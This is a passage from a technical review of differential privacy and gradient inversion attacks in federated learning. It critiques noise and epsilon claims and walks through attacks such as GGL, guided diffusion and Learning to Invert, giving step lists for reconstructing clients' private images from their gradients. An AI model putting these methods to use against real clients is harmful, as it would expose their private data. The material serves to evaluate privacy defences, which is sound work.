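An honest-but-curious server reads each update as it arrives. If the server adds noise after collecting the updates, the noise protects the published model from outsiders but does not protect clients from the server. Wei and colleagues credit server-side noise with stopping leaks at the server, which is true only if the attacker there reads the updates after the noise is added.

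In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own upload. Clients don't have to trust the server, but the noise from many clients accumulates. In a third arrangement, distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum to the server. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) reviews all three and reports that each lowers accuracy.

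The difference is large. The figures below assume 1,000 clients, C = 1 and one release with ε = 8, which requires noise of about 1.2 by Balle and Wang's formula.

| Who adds the noise | Noise on one client's upload | Noise in the average of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each client, in full | 1.2 | 0.038 |
| Each client, in shares | 0.038, hidden inside the sum | 0.0012 |
| The server | none | 0.0012 |

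Shared noise makes the average about 32 times as precise as full client-side noise, but the clients then depend on secure aggregation. If it failed and the server saw a single upload with noise of 0.038, the ε for that upload would be about 1,600.

Where the noise is added also determines which leaks it covers. Wei and colleagues consider an attacker who has broken into the client and reads gradients during local training. Noise added to each example's gradient is in place before this attacker reads it, but noise added just before the upload comes too late. They therefore deny that client-level noise protects single records. It does protect them in data that leave the device, because a client-level guarantee covers any change to a client's data, including a change to one record.

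### Rounds and random sampling

A client reveals some information in every round it joins. In the simplest accounting, the ε and δ values of the rounds add up. Gaussian noise allows a tighter calculation. T releases with noise σ reveal as much as one release with noise σ/√T, because an observer can average them. After 100 rounds at σ = 1.2, ε is about 209, compared with 800 by simple addition and 8 for a single round. Keeping the total at 8 would require σ = 12 in every round.

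Random sampling strengthens the guarantee. If a record enters a step with probability q, a step with guarantee ε has an effective ε of about ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With q = 0.01, an ε of 1 shrinks to 0.017. The benefit nearly disappears when the noise is weak, and an ε of 284 shrinks only to about 280. The benefit also requires that the observer not know who is in the sample. *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning* calls the random selection of clients essential for low privacy loss, but a server that selects the clients knows which of them took part, so only the sampling of records inside each client helps against it.

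### The noise in attack studies

Wu and colleagues added noise to the gradients, with σ = 0.1 for their image classifiers, 0.001 for a text classifier and 0.01 for a small language model. They call this differentially private and say ε grows at most in proportion to 1/σ, but they describe no clipping. Without a bound on the gradient, these noise levels don't guarantee any finite ε. If the gradients were clipped to C = 1, the exact formula with Δ = 2 and δ = 0.00001 would give the following values of ε for a single release.

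| σ | ε, exact formula | ε, textbook formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.01 million | 9,690 |
| 0.01 | 20,850 | 969 |
| 0.1 | 284 | 97 |
| 1.2 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 1.3 |

The textbook formula for Gaussian noise, σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, is valid only for ε below 1. For the weakest noise, which falls outside that range, it understates ε by a factor of about 200. Balle and Wang prove that when ε is large, it must be at least Δ²/2σ² for any practical δ, so cutting the noise tenfold raises ε about a hundredfold. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' rule that ε scales as 1/σ.

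Zhu and colleagues found that noise with a variance of 0.01 (σ = 0.1) was enough to stop their attack, and Wei and colleagues still cited that finding in 2023. Even with clipping at 1, this noise would give an ε of 284, so it was never strong by the standards of differential privacy. A later attack that succeeds at σ = 0.1 shows that this noise level does not reliably stop gradient inversion, but it does not weaken a guarantee of ε = 8.

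### Why small noise averages out

In a model with 15,000 parameters, a gradient of length 1 has entries of typical size 0.008, about a twelfth of the size of noise of 0.1. If the entries were independent, the server could recover little of the gradient. Balle and Wang give the best correction for independent normal entries, which shrinks every noisy value by the same factor. Here it would recover less than 1% of the gradient's squared length.

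But the entries are far from independent, because all 15,000 depend on one image and its label. In a fully connected first layer, the weight gradient for pixel x_j is δx_j, where δ is now the unit's error signal, and every unit gives another noisy reading of the same pixel. Suppose the error signals are all 0.5 and the server knows them. With noise of 0.1, one unit reveals the pixel's value to within about 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Averaging over 100 units reduces the error to 0.02, small enough for a clear picture.

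Clipping changes this result. If the image has 3,072 pixels with values around 0.5, the layer's gradient has a length of about 140. Clipping it to 1 shrinks the signal 140-fold while the noise stays at 0.1. The averaged error per pixel therefore rises from 0.02 to about 2.8, far more than the range from black to white. The same σ can leave an image exposed or hide its individual pixels, depending on the clipping bound, which an attack study may not report.

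Noise that hides individual pixels can still leave the image identifiable. Suppose the server only wants to decide which of two known images produced an upload, and their gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular, so they are √2 apart. With noise of 0.1, the server would guess correctly about 52% of the time from one typical entry. Using the whole vector, it would be wrong less than once in a trillion tries, because the differences add up consistently across the entries while the noise does not. Reconstructing an unknown photograph is harder than choosing between two images because there are far more candidates. But for an attacker who knows what photographs look like, it is easier than recovering 3,072 independent pixels, because natural images vary in far fewer ways.

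At σ = 1.2, the server would choose correctly between the same two images 72% of the time. If their gradients pointed in opposite directions, the worst case that clipping allows, it would be right 80% of the time. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) gives exact error rates of this kind, which depend only on Δ/σ, and uses them to set the noise directly. These rates are easier to interpret than the ratio of 3,000 to 1 that ε = 8 permits in theory.

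### What the noise costs in accuracy

The attacker benefits from the dependence between a gradient's entries, but the model has to train on the noisy vector itself. Noise on 15,000 entries has a length of about σ√15,000, or 122σ. At σ = 0.1 it is 12 times as long as a gradient clipped to length 1, and at σ = 1.2 it is 147 times as long. Averaging over clients reduces the noise, but if every client adds noise with σ = 1.2, it takes about 21,600 clients to bring its length down to 1, the maximum length of the averaged gradient. If each client instead adds only a share of the noise, so that the sum has σ = 1.2, 147 clients are enough.

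The noise does somewhat less damage than these lengths suggest, because most of it points in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions. Akarma and colleagues trained a network of about 178,000 parameters to recognise six human activities from motion sensors, with ten clients, 20 rounds and C = 1. At σ = 0.1, each client's noise was about 42 times as long as its clipped update, but accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

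| σ | Accuracy | ε after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | no guarantee |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 4,400 |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 235 |
| 1.0 | 38.2% | 77 |

The last column gives ε for replacing one client's data, calculated with Balle and Wang's formula at δ = 0.00001 with every client participating in every round. The paper's accounting gives a lower ε for σ = 0.5 than for σ = 1.0, which cannot be right because more noise should lower ε. The settings that kept the model accurate gave no meaningful guarantee, and even the noise that ruined its accuracy left ε far above 10. Averaging over ten clients does not reduce noise of this size enough to keep the model accurate.

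Other small federations face the same difficulty. Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, simulated four clients predicting the seed-coat colour of soybeans from gene variants. The model reached about 93% accuracy without noise and 80% to 85% at ε = 200. At ε = 10 it failed to learn, and its accuracy ranged from 16% to 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The task is unusually hard for DP-SGD because it has over 125,000 features and few records, but hospitals and laboratories that share genetic data may well have similar datasets. You et al. collect comparable figures from earlier work on client-side noise, in which accuracy fell by as much as 24% at ε = 10 and 52% at ε = 1.

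Accuracy also depends on how often noise is added. *Fed-IGTD* (2026), which converts tables into images for federated training, loses almost no accuracy when it adds noise in a single preparatory step. When it adds noise in every training round instead, accuracy falls markedly as ε shrinks on all five of its datasets, though the experiments used only three random seeds.

Better optimisers have recovered part of the accuracy lost to differential privacy. *DP-FedAdamW* (2026) reports 77.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, almost six percentage points above the best earlier method it tested.

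The most encouraging results come from very large populations. Pelikan and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained a speech recogniser with 250 million parameters. At first the noise overwhelmed the gradients, as expected for gradients of that length. They solved this by clipping each layer separately and scaling the server's update layer by layer. Extrapolating from their results, they estimate that a guarantee of ε = 7.2 for each user, with δ at one in a billion, would raise the word error rate by 1.3 percentage points, and that ε = 4.5 with a smaller population would raise it by 4.6 points. The approach needs at least several million users. Each client adds only a share of the noise, and that share shrinks as more clients join a round, so the ε applies to the combined update. A server that could read individual uploads would see them with far less noise.

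## Attacks that search for an image while imitating the defence

When noise or compression provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, how well it protects the client depends on the attacker. An attacker who knows how the client altered the gradient can use that knowledge in the search and fill in missing image details from a prior. But a strong prior produces a convincing image whether or not the gradient supports it, so the sharpness of a reconstruction doesn't show how much of it came from the client's data.

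### The best attack on a known defence

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, work out what the best possible attacker would do. They describe the defence by p(g|x), the probability that a client with input x sends the gradient g, and the prior by p(x). The attacker sees g, answers with one image f(g), and succeeds if the true image lies within a distance r of the answer. The chance of success is the total probability of all the images in that ball:

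P(success | g) = ∫ p(x|g) dx, over all x within r of f(g)

The best answer is therefore the centre of the ball that holds the most probability. Bayes' rule gives p(x|g) = p(g|x)·p(x)/p(g), and p(g) is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can ignore it. As r shrinks, the best answer becomes the single most probable image:

maximise over x: log p(g|x) + log p(x)

The first term measures how well a candidate image explains the observed gradient, given the defence, and the second measures how plausible the image is regardless of the gradient.

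Adding noise gives the prior more weight relative to the observed gradient. Suppose the attacker must choose between a common image A, with a prior probability of 0.9, and a rare image B, with 0.1. The client holds B and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to a gradient of a few entries. The observed gradient lies at squared distance 0.05 from A's gradient and 0.01 from B's. For Gaussian noise, log p(g|x) is a constant minus the squared distance divided by 2σ². The distance term is −2.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so the log-likelihood is 2.0 higher for B. But the log prior is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher for A, so even the best attacker picks the wrong image. If σ were 0.05 and the distances were the same, the log-likelihood would be 8 higher for B and the attacker would be right.

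Older attacks are special cases of the Bayesian attack. Zhu and colleagues minimised the squared distance between gradients, which is optimal when the noise is Gaussian and the prior is uniform. Geiping and colleagues used total variation as the prior and replaced log p(g|x) with cosine similarity. This replacement makes sense only if the gradient's length is bounded, for example by clipping. (The formula in the Bayesian paper has a minus sign before the cosine, which would favour mismatched gradients and is presumably a mistake.) Yin and colleagues' GradInversion assumes Gaussian noise and uses a richer prior that also draws on batch-normalisation statistics.

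The formula also says how heavily an attacker should lean on the prior. Multiplying the Gaussian case by −2σ² gives

minimise over x: ‖∇L(x) − g‖² − 2σ²·log p(x)

so doubling the noise quadruples the weight of the prior. Without noise the prior only breaks ties between inputs that have the same gradient, which fits the earlier finding that total variation added almost nothing to an attack on undefended gradients.

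Nobody can run this attack exactly on photographs, because nobody knows p(x) for them. Balunović and colleagues use total variation in its place and average the two log terms over random points in the ball. That average is only a lower bound on the quantity they want to maximise, and the search can still stall. They therefore test an approximate attack that uses an exact description of the defence but only a rough model of the images.

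### What knowledge of the defence is worth

They compared this attack with three that match gradients by squared distance, absolute distance or cosine similarity. All four used the same prior and attacked single images. The defences added Gaussian or Laplacian noise of scale 0.1 to the gradient, either directly or after setting a random half of its entries to zero. The table gives the mean PSNR in decibels over 100 CIFAR-10 images, using an untrained network.

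| Defence | Attack that knows the defence | Squared distance | Absolute distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 21.86 | 21.81 | 21.49 | 21.53 |
| Laplacian noise | 21.87 | 21.02 | 21.89 | 20.87 |
| Pruning, then Gaussian noise | 20.73 | 16.60 | 16.20 | 18.73 |
| Pruning, then Laplacian noise | 20.54 | 16.25 | 16.13 | 17.40 |

Knowing the defence made little difference when noise was the only defence. In theory, it should make no difference compared with using squared distance against Gaussian noise or absolute distance against Laplacian noise, because those are already the right objectives. After 500 training steps, the simpler attacks beat the informed one by 0.7 dB in each of these cases, so gaps of that size probably reflect tuning and chance in the search.

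The gain comes from the rows with pruning, where the informed attack beat the best alternative by about 2 to 3 dB, both before training and after 500 steps. Suppose the server receives an entry of 0.02, and a candidate's gradient has 0.7 in that position. Under squared distance with σ = 0.1, this mismatch lowers the candidate's log-probability by 23, enough to rule it out. An attacker who knows that the client zeroes half the entries will conclude that it probably zeroed this one, and the reduction shrinks to about 0.7.

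A better prior also helped more when the defence removed more of the gradient. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Balunović and colleagues penalised pixel values outside the range 0 to 1, which raised the PSNR of the squared-distance attack by 0.1 dB under Gaussian noise and 0.5 dB under pruning with noise.

### Defences that leave part of the gradient intact

The same paper attacks three defences that their designers had tested only against existing attacks. None has a guarantee like that of differential privacy, and each left information the attacker could use.

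Soteria alters the gradient of one fully connected layer. The client prunes the entries of that layer's input that reveal most about the image and computes the layer's gradient from the rest. It sends the true gradients of all other layers. Balunović and colleagues ignore the defended layer and search for an image whose gradients match in the other layers. In their network the defended layer held about 80% of the weights, and they pruned 80% of its input, yet the attack still recovered close copies of CIFAR-10 images. Stronger pruning would not stop the attack, because the attacker ignores that layer. An attacker who does not know which layer to ignore can try each in turn.

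ATS (Automatic Transformation Search) changes the images instead of the gradient. The client applies a sequence of transformations to each image, usually three to six, chosen to make its gradient hard to invert. The existing attack by Geiping and colleagues still recovered high-quality images during the first 10 to 20 training steps. Quality then declined, and by step 50 the attack no longer worked reliably. Much of ATS's good record seems to come from tests on networks that had already trained for a while. It gives little protection to a client that joins in the opening rounds.

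The random numbers in *PRECODE* (2021) affect every layer but still fail to hide the input. The defence inserts a bottleneck that replaces the network's internal representation of the image with a random sample drawn around it. The loss then depends on the sample, and the paper concludes that the gradient holds no direct information about the input. But in a fully connected first layer, the sampling changes only the error signal δ, which cancels when the server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient. If the random sample lowers δ from 0.5 to 0.3 in the earlier example, the client sends (0.06, 0.21) and 0.3, and the division still gives (0.2, 0.7). On a network of fully connected layers, Balunović and colleagues reached a PSNR above 150 dB, which corresponds to an MSE below 10⁻¹⁵, about the size of a computer's rounding errors.

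Division does not work on a convolutional network, so the attacker has to search for the image, and PRECODE makes that search harder. Its bottleneck draws new random numbers every time the attacker computes a candidate's gradient, so the same image gives a different gradient at each step. *Combining Stochastic Defenses to Resist Gradient Inversion* (2022) traces most of the disturbance to the layers after the sampling, whose large gradients dominate the distance the attacker is minimising. As with Soteria, the attacker can leave out the affected layers, here by matching only those before the bottleneck. A later study of PRECODE, *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023), moves the bottleneck earlier, between the second and third convolutional layers, so that the sampling affects more of the gradient and leaves fewer unaffected layers to match.

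The reconstructed detail in all these cases comes from the client's data rather than from a strong prior, because the attacks use no prior stronger than total variation and the division uses none.

### Repairing the objective for compressed gradients

Compression changes every layer, so the attacker cannot ignore the damaged part. Wu and colleagues instead rewrote the objectives of older attacks to fit each compressor, so that the attacks would be fair baselines.

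For pruned gradients, the attack computes the cosine similarity only over the entries that survived. When the server receives (0, −0.7, 0, 0, 0.5), the attack compares the second and fifth entries, and the true input gets a perfect score. But this ignores the information in the zeros. A wrong input with the gradient (3, −0.7, 2, −4, 0.5) also gets a perfect score, although a client holding it would have kept the 3 and the −4. Pruning each candidate's gradient by the client's rule would distinguish this input from the true one.

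For the signs of a single image's gradient, they penalise only the entries where the candidate has the wrong sign. If s_i is the sign the server received, the loss is

Σ max(−s_i · ∇_iL(x′), 0)²

If the received signs are (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), the true input has a loss of 0. A candidate with the gradient (0.2, −0.1, −0.3, −0.4, 0.6) has the wrong sign in the third entry and a loss of 0.09. Dividing that gradient by ten cuts the loss to 0.0009 without correcting the sign, and a gradient of zero has a loss of 0. The search can therefore move towards images that the model already fits well, regardless of what they show.

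A batch needs a different attack because the client in these tests compresses each example's gradient to signs and then averages them, so the server cannot tell which signs came from which image. The attacker cannot imitate this step with the sign function itself, which is flat everywhere except at zero and so gives the search no direction to move in. Wu and colleagues replace it with tanh, a smooth curve that rises from −1 to 1. They apply tanh to each dummy image's gradient, average the results, and compare the average with the received one by cosine similarity. Tanh is close to the sign function only for inputs far from zero. The tanh of 2 is 0.96, but the tanh of 0.008, a typical entry in a gradient of length 1 with 15,000 parameters, is still 0.008. Tanh therefore barely resembles the sign function here unless the attacker first multiplies the gradient by a large number.

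Even when the search imitated the defence, it recovered CIFAR-10 images poorly. On LeNet, the better of the two search attacks tested was that of *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (2021), which uses a generative model to search for the image. Its PSNR on single images fell from 33.4 dB without a defence to 13.6 dB with signs and 14.4 dB with 99% pruning, only slightly above the 12 dB of a flat image in the dataset's mean colour. On the larger ResNet20 it reached 10.4 dB and 6.3 dB, worse than the flat image, but it reached only 12.6 dB there even without a defence. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on auxiliary data to invert the defended gradients directly, and it scored higher under every defence. Luo and colleagues obtained near-perfect copies with a similar correction to the search, but their images were simple digits and their defence left ten times the share of gradient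 entries. Correcting the objective ensures that the true image gets the best possible score, but the search may still fail to find it, and other images may score as well.

### Searching only among realistic images

An attacker can shrink the search by refusing to consider anything that doesn't look like a photograph. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator G, trained to turn a short vector z of random numbers into an image that a second network cannot tell from a real one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, combine such a generator with an imitation of the defence. Their attack, GGL, searches for the vector z instead of the pixels:

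minimise over z: ‖g − T(∇L(G(z)))‖² + λR(z)

Here T is the attacker's copy of the defence, and R penalises vectors unlike those the generator trained on.

1. Read the label from the last layer's gradient, as *iDLG* does.
2. Estimate the defence from the gradient. The length of each layer's gradient serves as the clipping bound, the share of non-zero entries gives the pruning rate, and the zeros in a layer defended by Soteria show which entries the client removed.
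3. Generate images from a set of vectors z and compute their gradients.
4. Apply the same clipping or pruning to those gradients and compare them with the observed one.
5. Choose new vectors near the ones that did best, and repeat from step 3.

Step 5 uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that doesn't differentiate through the generator. A standard gradient-based optimiser did slightly better on small images of faces, but on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, it recovered only the label.

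Li and colleagues attacked an untrained ResNet-18 that had processed one image in one step. The network classified either 32 × 32 pixel faces by gender or 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photographs. For the faces, the attack used a generator trained on 162,000 other faces from the same collection. For the photographs, it used BigGAN, a ready-made ImageNet generator. The defences were noise with σ = 0.1, clipping at 4, 90% pruning, and Soteria with 80% pruning. Each table cell gives the PSNR in decibels and then LPIPS, for which lower is better.

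| Defence | Faces, GGL | Faces, Geiping and colleagues | ImageNet, GGL | ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 11.1 / 0.19 | 3.1 / 0.83 | 5.7 / 0.59 | 5.1 / 0.87 |
| Clipping | 11.2 / 0.17 | 12.7 / 0.30 | 6.5 / 0.56 | 8.4 / 0.75 |
| Pruning | 11.1 / 0.16 | 3.9 / 0.80 | 6.7 / 0.52 | 5.2 / 0.88 |
| Soteria | 10.1 / 0.26 | 4.6 / 0.80 | 6.0 / 0.57 | 4.3 / 0.87 |

GGL scores far better than the older attack on LPIPS in every row. The older attack has the higher PSNR under clipping, as expected of a method that compares only directions. GGL uses both a generator and a copy of the defence, while the older attack uses neither, so the table cannot show how much each contributed.

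It is also unclear how much GGL recovered from the gradient. These PSNR figures imply a pixel scale from 0 to 1, on which a plain mid-grey image never has an MSE above 0.25 and so scores at least 6.0 dB on any photograph. GGL's ImageNet scores, from 5.7 to 6.7 dB, are close to that minimum. Its LPIPS of 0.52 to 0.59 is also unimpressive, since Yue and colleagues found an average of 0.63 between BigGAN images and arbitrary ImageNet photographs of the same class, though at a smaller size. An attacker who read only the label and generated a picture of that class might therefore come close to GGL. The published examples do match their originals in composition more often than chance would suggest, but most of the visible detail must come from the generator.

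The reconstructed faces are stronger evidence of a leak. GGL did not recover the person's face, but it correctly reproduced their gender, hair style and colour, skin colour, head position and background colour. The label covers only gender, so an attacker without the gradient would have to guess the rest. This leak harms the client's privacy even though the reconstructed face is not a real person's.

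When the private image was unlike what the generator usually produces, GGL's reconstruction resembled the generator's usual output instead. GGL showed one object facing a different way and left the person out of a photograph of a person with a Bernese mountain dog, presumably because few pictures of that breed include people. Li and colleagues also found that the image whose gradient matched best was not the one that looked most like the original, so a longer search would not necessarily have fixed these errors.

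They also tested clipping and noise together, which they called the defence used in local and distributed differential privacy. The combination gave the worst reconstruction of the settings they compared, though the image was still recognisable. But by Balle and Wang's result, a clipping bound of 4 and σ = 0.1 give an ε of at least 3,200, so the test did not cover noise strong enough to give a useful guarantee. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* reports that sufficiently strong Gaussian noise stopped its own generator-based attack.

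### A coarse search and a clean-up network

Yue and colleagues also reduce the number of unknowns, but without a generator in the search. Their attack looks for a small version of the image, enlarges it by standard interpolation, computes the gradient of the enlarged version, and adjusts the small one until that gradient matches the observed one. For a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels, shrinking each side by a factor of four cuts the unknowns from 49,152 to 3,072. The result is blurry, so a neural network sharpens it. They trained this network to restore images from ImageNet's public training set that they had shrunk, blurred and covered with noise.

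Because the search and the clean-up are separate steps, the source of the detail is easier to trace than in GGL. The only assumption about photographs built into the search is that they are smooth, so the layout, large shapes and rough colours come from the client's update. The clean-up network supplies the rest, which is 15 of every 16 pixel values.

The setting was harder than in most earlier work. Each client held 16 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and trained on them for five local epochs before sending its update. The attacker knew the labels, and the networks had no batch-normalisation layers. Without a defence, the attack recovered images close to the originals from LeNet, VGG-7 and ResNet-18, while the method of Geiping and colleagues recovered nothing useful. The five epochs probably added little difficulty. In the paper's update rule, each epoch is a single step on all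 16 images, and at a learning rate of 0.005 the parameters probably moved so little that the update resembled one gradient multiplied by five. With 128 images in the batch, the best reconstructions still showed the content of the originals, but the worst were almost unrecognisable.

Both parts of the attack proved necessary. Without the clean-up network, 100 iterations gave distorted, blurry pictures with some visible structure. The network could not repair the output of 20,000 iterations of ordinary matching without the coarse search. Together, the two parts improved LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2 and cut the number of iterations from about 10,000 to about 100. The clean-up network's failure on its own suggests that it was not simply inventing plausible photographs, since it would then have produced some here too. Shrinking the search space further did not always help. When the researchers replaced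 simple shrinking with learned codes of 8,192, 2,048 and 512 numbers, all three converged faster than a search over pixels, but the two shorter codes were slower than the longest.

Compression did little to stop the attack by Yue and colleagues. They tested rounding gradients to three bits, with and without randomness, and pruning 95% of the entries, and in each case the reconstructions looked much like the originals. For these tests they matched the compressed gradient directly, without imitating the defence. With so few unknowns, the search apparently works even with an imperfect objective. When the compressor kept only the signs of the gradient, they changed the objective to the squared distance between the tanh of the candidate's gradient and the received signs. The resulting images had weak contrast, which they corrected with a standard image filter. SSIM averaged only 0.37, partly because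 the colours had shifted, but the main objects and the structure of the background were visible. The evidence for these results is mainly pictures, with few scores for each compressor.

The attack also produced recognisable images from clients using Soteria and PRECODE. To test noise, the researchers used Fed-CDP, Wei and colleagues' method, which clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to it. They set the clipping bound to 4. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, where the noise vector is as long as the clipped gradient, most of the structure of the images survived. The images degraded gradually as the noise increased, and some structure was still visible at −20 dB, where the noise vector is ten times as long as the clipped gradient. At that level, the trained model's accuracy had dropped severely.

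The paper pairs the ratios −20, −15, −10, −5 and 0 dB with ε values of 108.0, 15.2, 4.6, 1.9 and 1.0. The order appears to be reversed, because it gives the strongest noise the weakest guarantee. If it is, the main result at 0 dB belongs to an ε of 108, which is hardly any privacy by the usual standards. The faint structure at −20 dB would then belong to an ε of 1.0, but that value cannot apply to a single upload that the server reads directly. If one image's gradient reaches the clipping bound and the noise vector is ten times as long as the gradient, Balle and Wang's result implies that ε is at least the number of parameters divided by 50, or 300 for a network with 15,000 parameters. Yue and colleagues' broader claim that differential privacy does not imply protection against reconstruction therefore needs a test with stronger noise.

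Their plot of accuracy against leakage also needs careful reading, since the trade-off it shows combines two different tasks. They measured leakage on ImageNet photographs but accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the clean-up network had already trained on ImageNet.

In a final experiment, they passed the recovered image to BigGAN and searched for the generated picture that most resembled it. To score the result, they had a separate network tag both pictures with words such as "bird", "snow" or "grass", then divided the number of shared tags by the number of distinct tags.

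| Image | PSNR, cleaned image | PSNR, generated image | Tag overlap, cleaned | Tag overlap, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 22.1 dB | 14.9 dB | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Mailbox | 21.3 dB | 14.5 dB | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Robin | 20.8 dB | 15.3 dB | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Butterfly | 21.3 dB | 13.9 dB | 0.31 | 0.58 |

Yue and colleagues take the higher overlap as a sign that more meaning leaked, but the generated picture contains no information about the client that the cleaned one lacks, because the generator worked only from the cleaned picture and the label. The robin shows the problem with relying on tag overlap. Its cleaned image has an overlap of 0.25, the same as the average for unrelated photographs of the same class, although at 20.8 dB it is much closer to the private photograph than they are. The tagging network probably had trouble with blurry pictures. Polishing an image makes the leak easier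 for a person or a program to read, but it can add things that were not in the private photograph. For human faces, the generated pictures did not reveal the person's identity.

### Diffusion models and noisy gradients

Diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, seem well suited to noisy gradients because they learn to remove noise. During training, a network learns to predict the Gaussian noise added to images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

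Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, use the client's gradient to steer this process. At every step, the attack estimates the finished image from the current noisy one and computes the gradient that the estimate would produce in the client's model. It then updates the image by combining the diffusion model's usual step with one that brings this gradient closer to the observed one. The attack doesn't retrain the diffusion model, and it doesn't need a special copy of the defence because the squared distance between the two gradients already suits Gaussian noise.

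The test used 256 × 256 pixel face images from CelebA, one at a time, with a small convolutional network and no clipping. The noise had a variance of 0.01 (σ = 0.1). Besides attacks already described, the comparison includes GIFD, which searches a GAN's internal features, and an earlier attack that fine-tunes a diffusion model. Scores are PSNR in decibels.

| Attack | No noise | Noise variance 0.01 |
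|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 13.18 | 6.59 |
| Geiping and colleagues | 17.08 | 11.27 |
| GradInversion | 16.51 | 10.50 |
| *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* | 13.39 | 12.13 |
| GGL (Li and colleagues) | 17.49 | 13.90 |
| GIFD | 20.05 | 13.71 |
| Fine-tuned diffusion model | 29.45 | 11.67 |
| Guided diffusion (Meng and colleagues) | 41.12 | 14.98 |

Without noise, guided diffusion far outperforms the other attacks and recovers almost exact copies. With noise, its lead over GGL shrinks from 23.6 dB to 1.1 dB. Even that lead is doubtful, because guided diffusion's score of 14.98 dB comes from the best point in the run. The reconstruction first approaches the private photograph, then moves away from it as the search begins to fit the noise. Meng and colleagues found the best point by comparing each intermediate image with the private one, which a real attacker could not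 do. The paper concludes that adding noise alone does not protect gradients, but its figures suggest that noise of this size removed most of what the attack could otherwise recover. At a variance of 0.1, the score fell to 9.0 dB. Noise with a variance of 0.0001 was much less effective and left the score at 28.0 dB.

Other ordinary conditions weakened the attack as much as the noise did. With no defence, a batch of eight images lowered the score to 12.1 dB, below the score for a single image with noise. Against an undefended ResNet-18, the attack reached only 10.8 dB on faces.

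The diffusion model was trained on FFHQ, a dataset of faces, and the images in the noise test were also faces. The paper nevertheless describes the attack as free of prior knowledge about the private images, because they came from a different dataset. The tests on other subjects used undefended gradients. With the same small network, reconstructions reached 26 dB for indoor and outdoor scenes and 27 dB for ImageNet photographs, compared with 41 dB for faces. Some of that gap may reflect how hard the pictures are to reconstruct, but it is also what we would expect if the prior contributed to the results. The prior should contribute more under noise, for the same reason that the best attacker chose the common image A over the true image B. Every attack in the comparison uses the gradient, so we cannot tell how much of the 15 dB a typical face would have scored by itself.

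Schwethelm, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models*, examined how the prior affects a diffusion-based attack on DP-SGD. The attack's success depended strongly on how closely the images used to train the prior resembled the target. A defence tested with a poorly matched prior can therefore look safer than it is for a client whose photographs resemble public ones, such as portraits or standard medical scans.

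Attackers can also use diffusion models before or after the search for an image. *Mjolnir* (2024) trains one on gradients to remove the noise from the client's gradient before the search, with separate procedures for attackers who know the noise level and those who don't. *GUIDE* (2025) uses one to clean up the output of an existing attack, much as Yue and colleagues used their sharpening network. An attacker who cleans the gradient first can check the final image against it. Detail that a model adds after the search isn't checked this way, so it can be wrong without the attacker noticing.

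## A model trained on auxiliary data to invert defended image gradients

The attacks described so far start a new search for every private image, and a defence can make that search fail even when the gradient still identifies the image. An attacker who has images similar to the private ones can instead train a neural network in advance to turn defended gradients directly into images. Wu and colleagues call this attack Learning to Invert (LTI). It doesn't need a special objective for each defence, and the attacker only has to be able to run the defence on its own data.

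### Training the inverter

LTI assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows the model's current parameters and the defence, and holds auxiliary images. The attack has six steps.

1. Draw a batch of auxiliary images with their labels.
2. Compute the gradient of each image on the current model.
3. Apply the defence to each gradient and add up the results, as in the real training round.
4. Feed the sum to a second neural network, the inverter, which outputs a batch of images.
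5. Compare the output with the auxiliary images, adjust the inverter to reduce the error, and repeat from step 1.
6. When training ends, feed the inverter the defended gradient from the real clients.

If D is the defence, h the inverter with parameters θ, and S a batch of auxiliary examples (x_i, y_i), the training objective is

minimise over θ: E_S [ ℓ( h_θ( Σ_i D(∇L(x_i, y_i)) ), S ) ]

Step 3 makes the attack adaptive. LTI never differentiates through the defence, so discontinuities and randomness in it cause no difficulty, whereas the search attack on averaged signs had to replace the sign function with tanh. If the defence adds Gaussian noise, the attacker can draw new noise each time it reuses an auxiliary image, producing many different training examples from each image.

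The loss ℓ has to cope with the fact that a summed gradient does not reveal the order of the images. Suppose a batch holds a dark image with pixel value 0.1 and a bright one with 0.9, and the inverter returns 0.8 and 0.2. Compared in the listed order, the squared errors add up to 0.98, although the inverter has found both images almost exactly. A network trained with that loss would learn to return 0.5 twice, since either order is equally likely. Wu and colleagues therefore take the smallest total error over all possible pairings π:

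ℓ = min over π: Σ_i ‖x̂_i − x_π(i)‖²

In the example, the best pairing has an error of only 0.02. A batch of four has 24 pairings, few enough to try them all. Larger batches have too many, but standard assignment algorithms can find the best pairing without trying every one.

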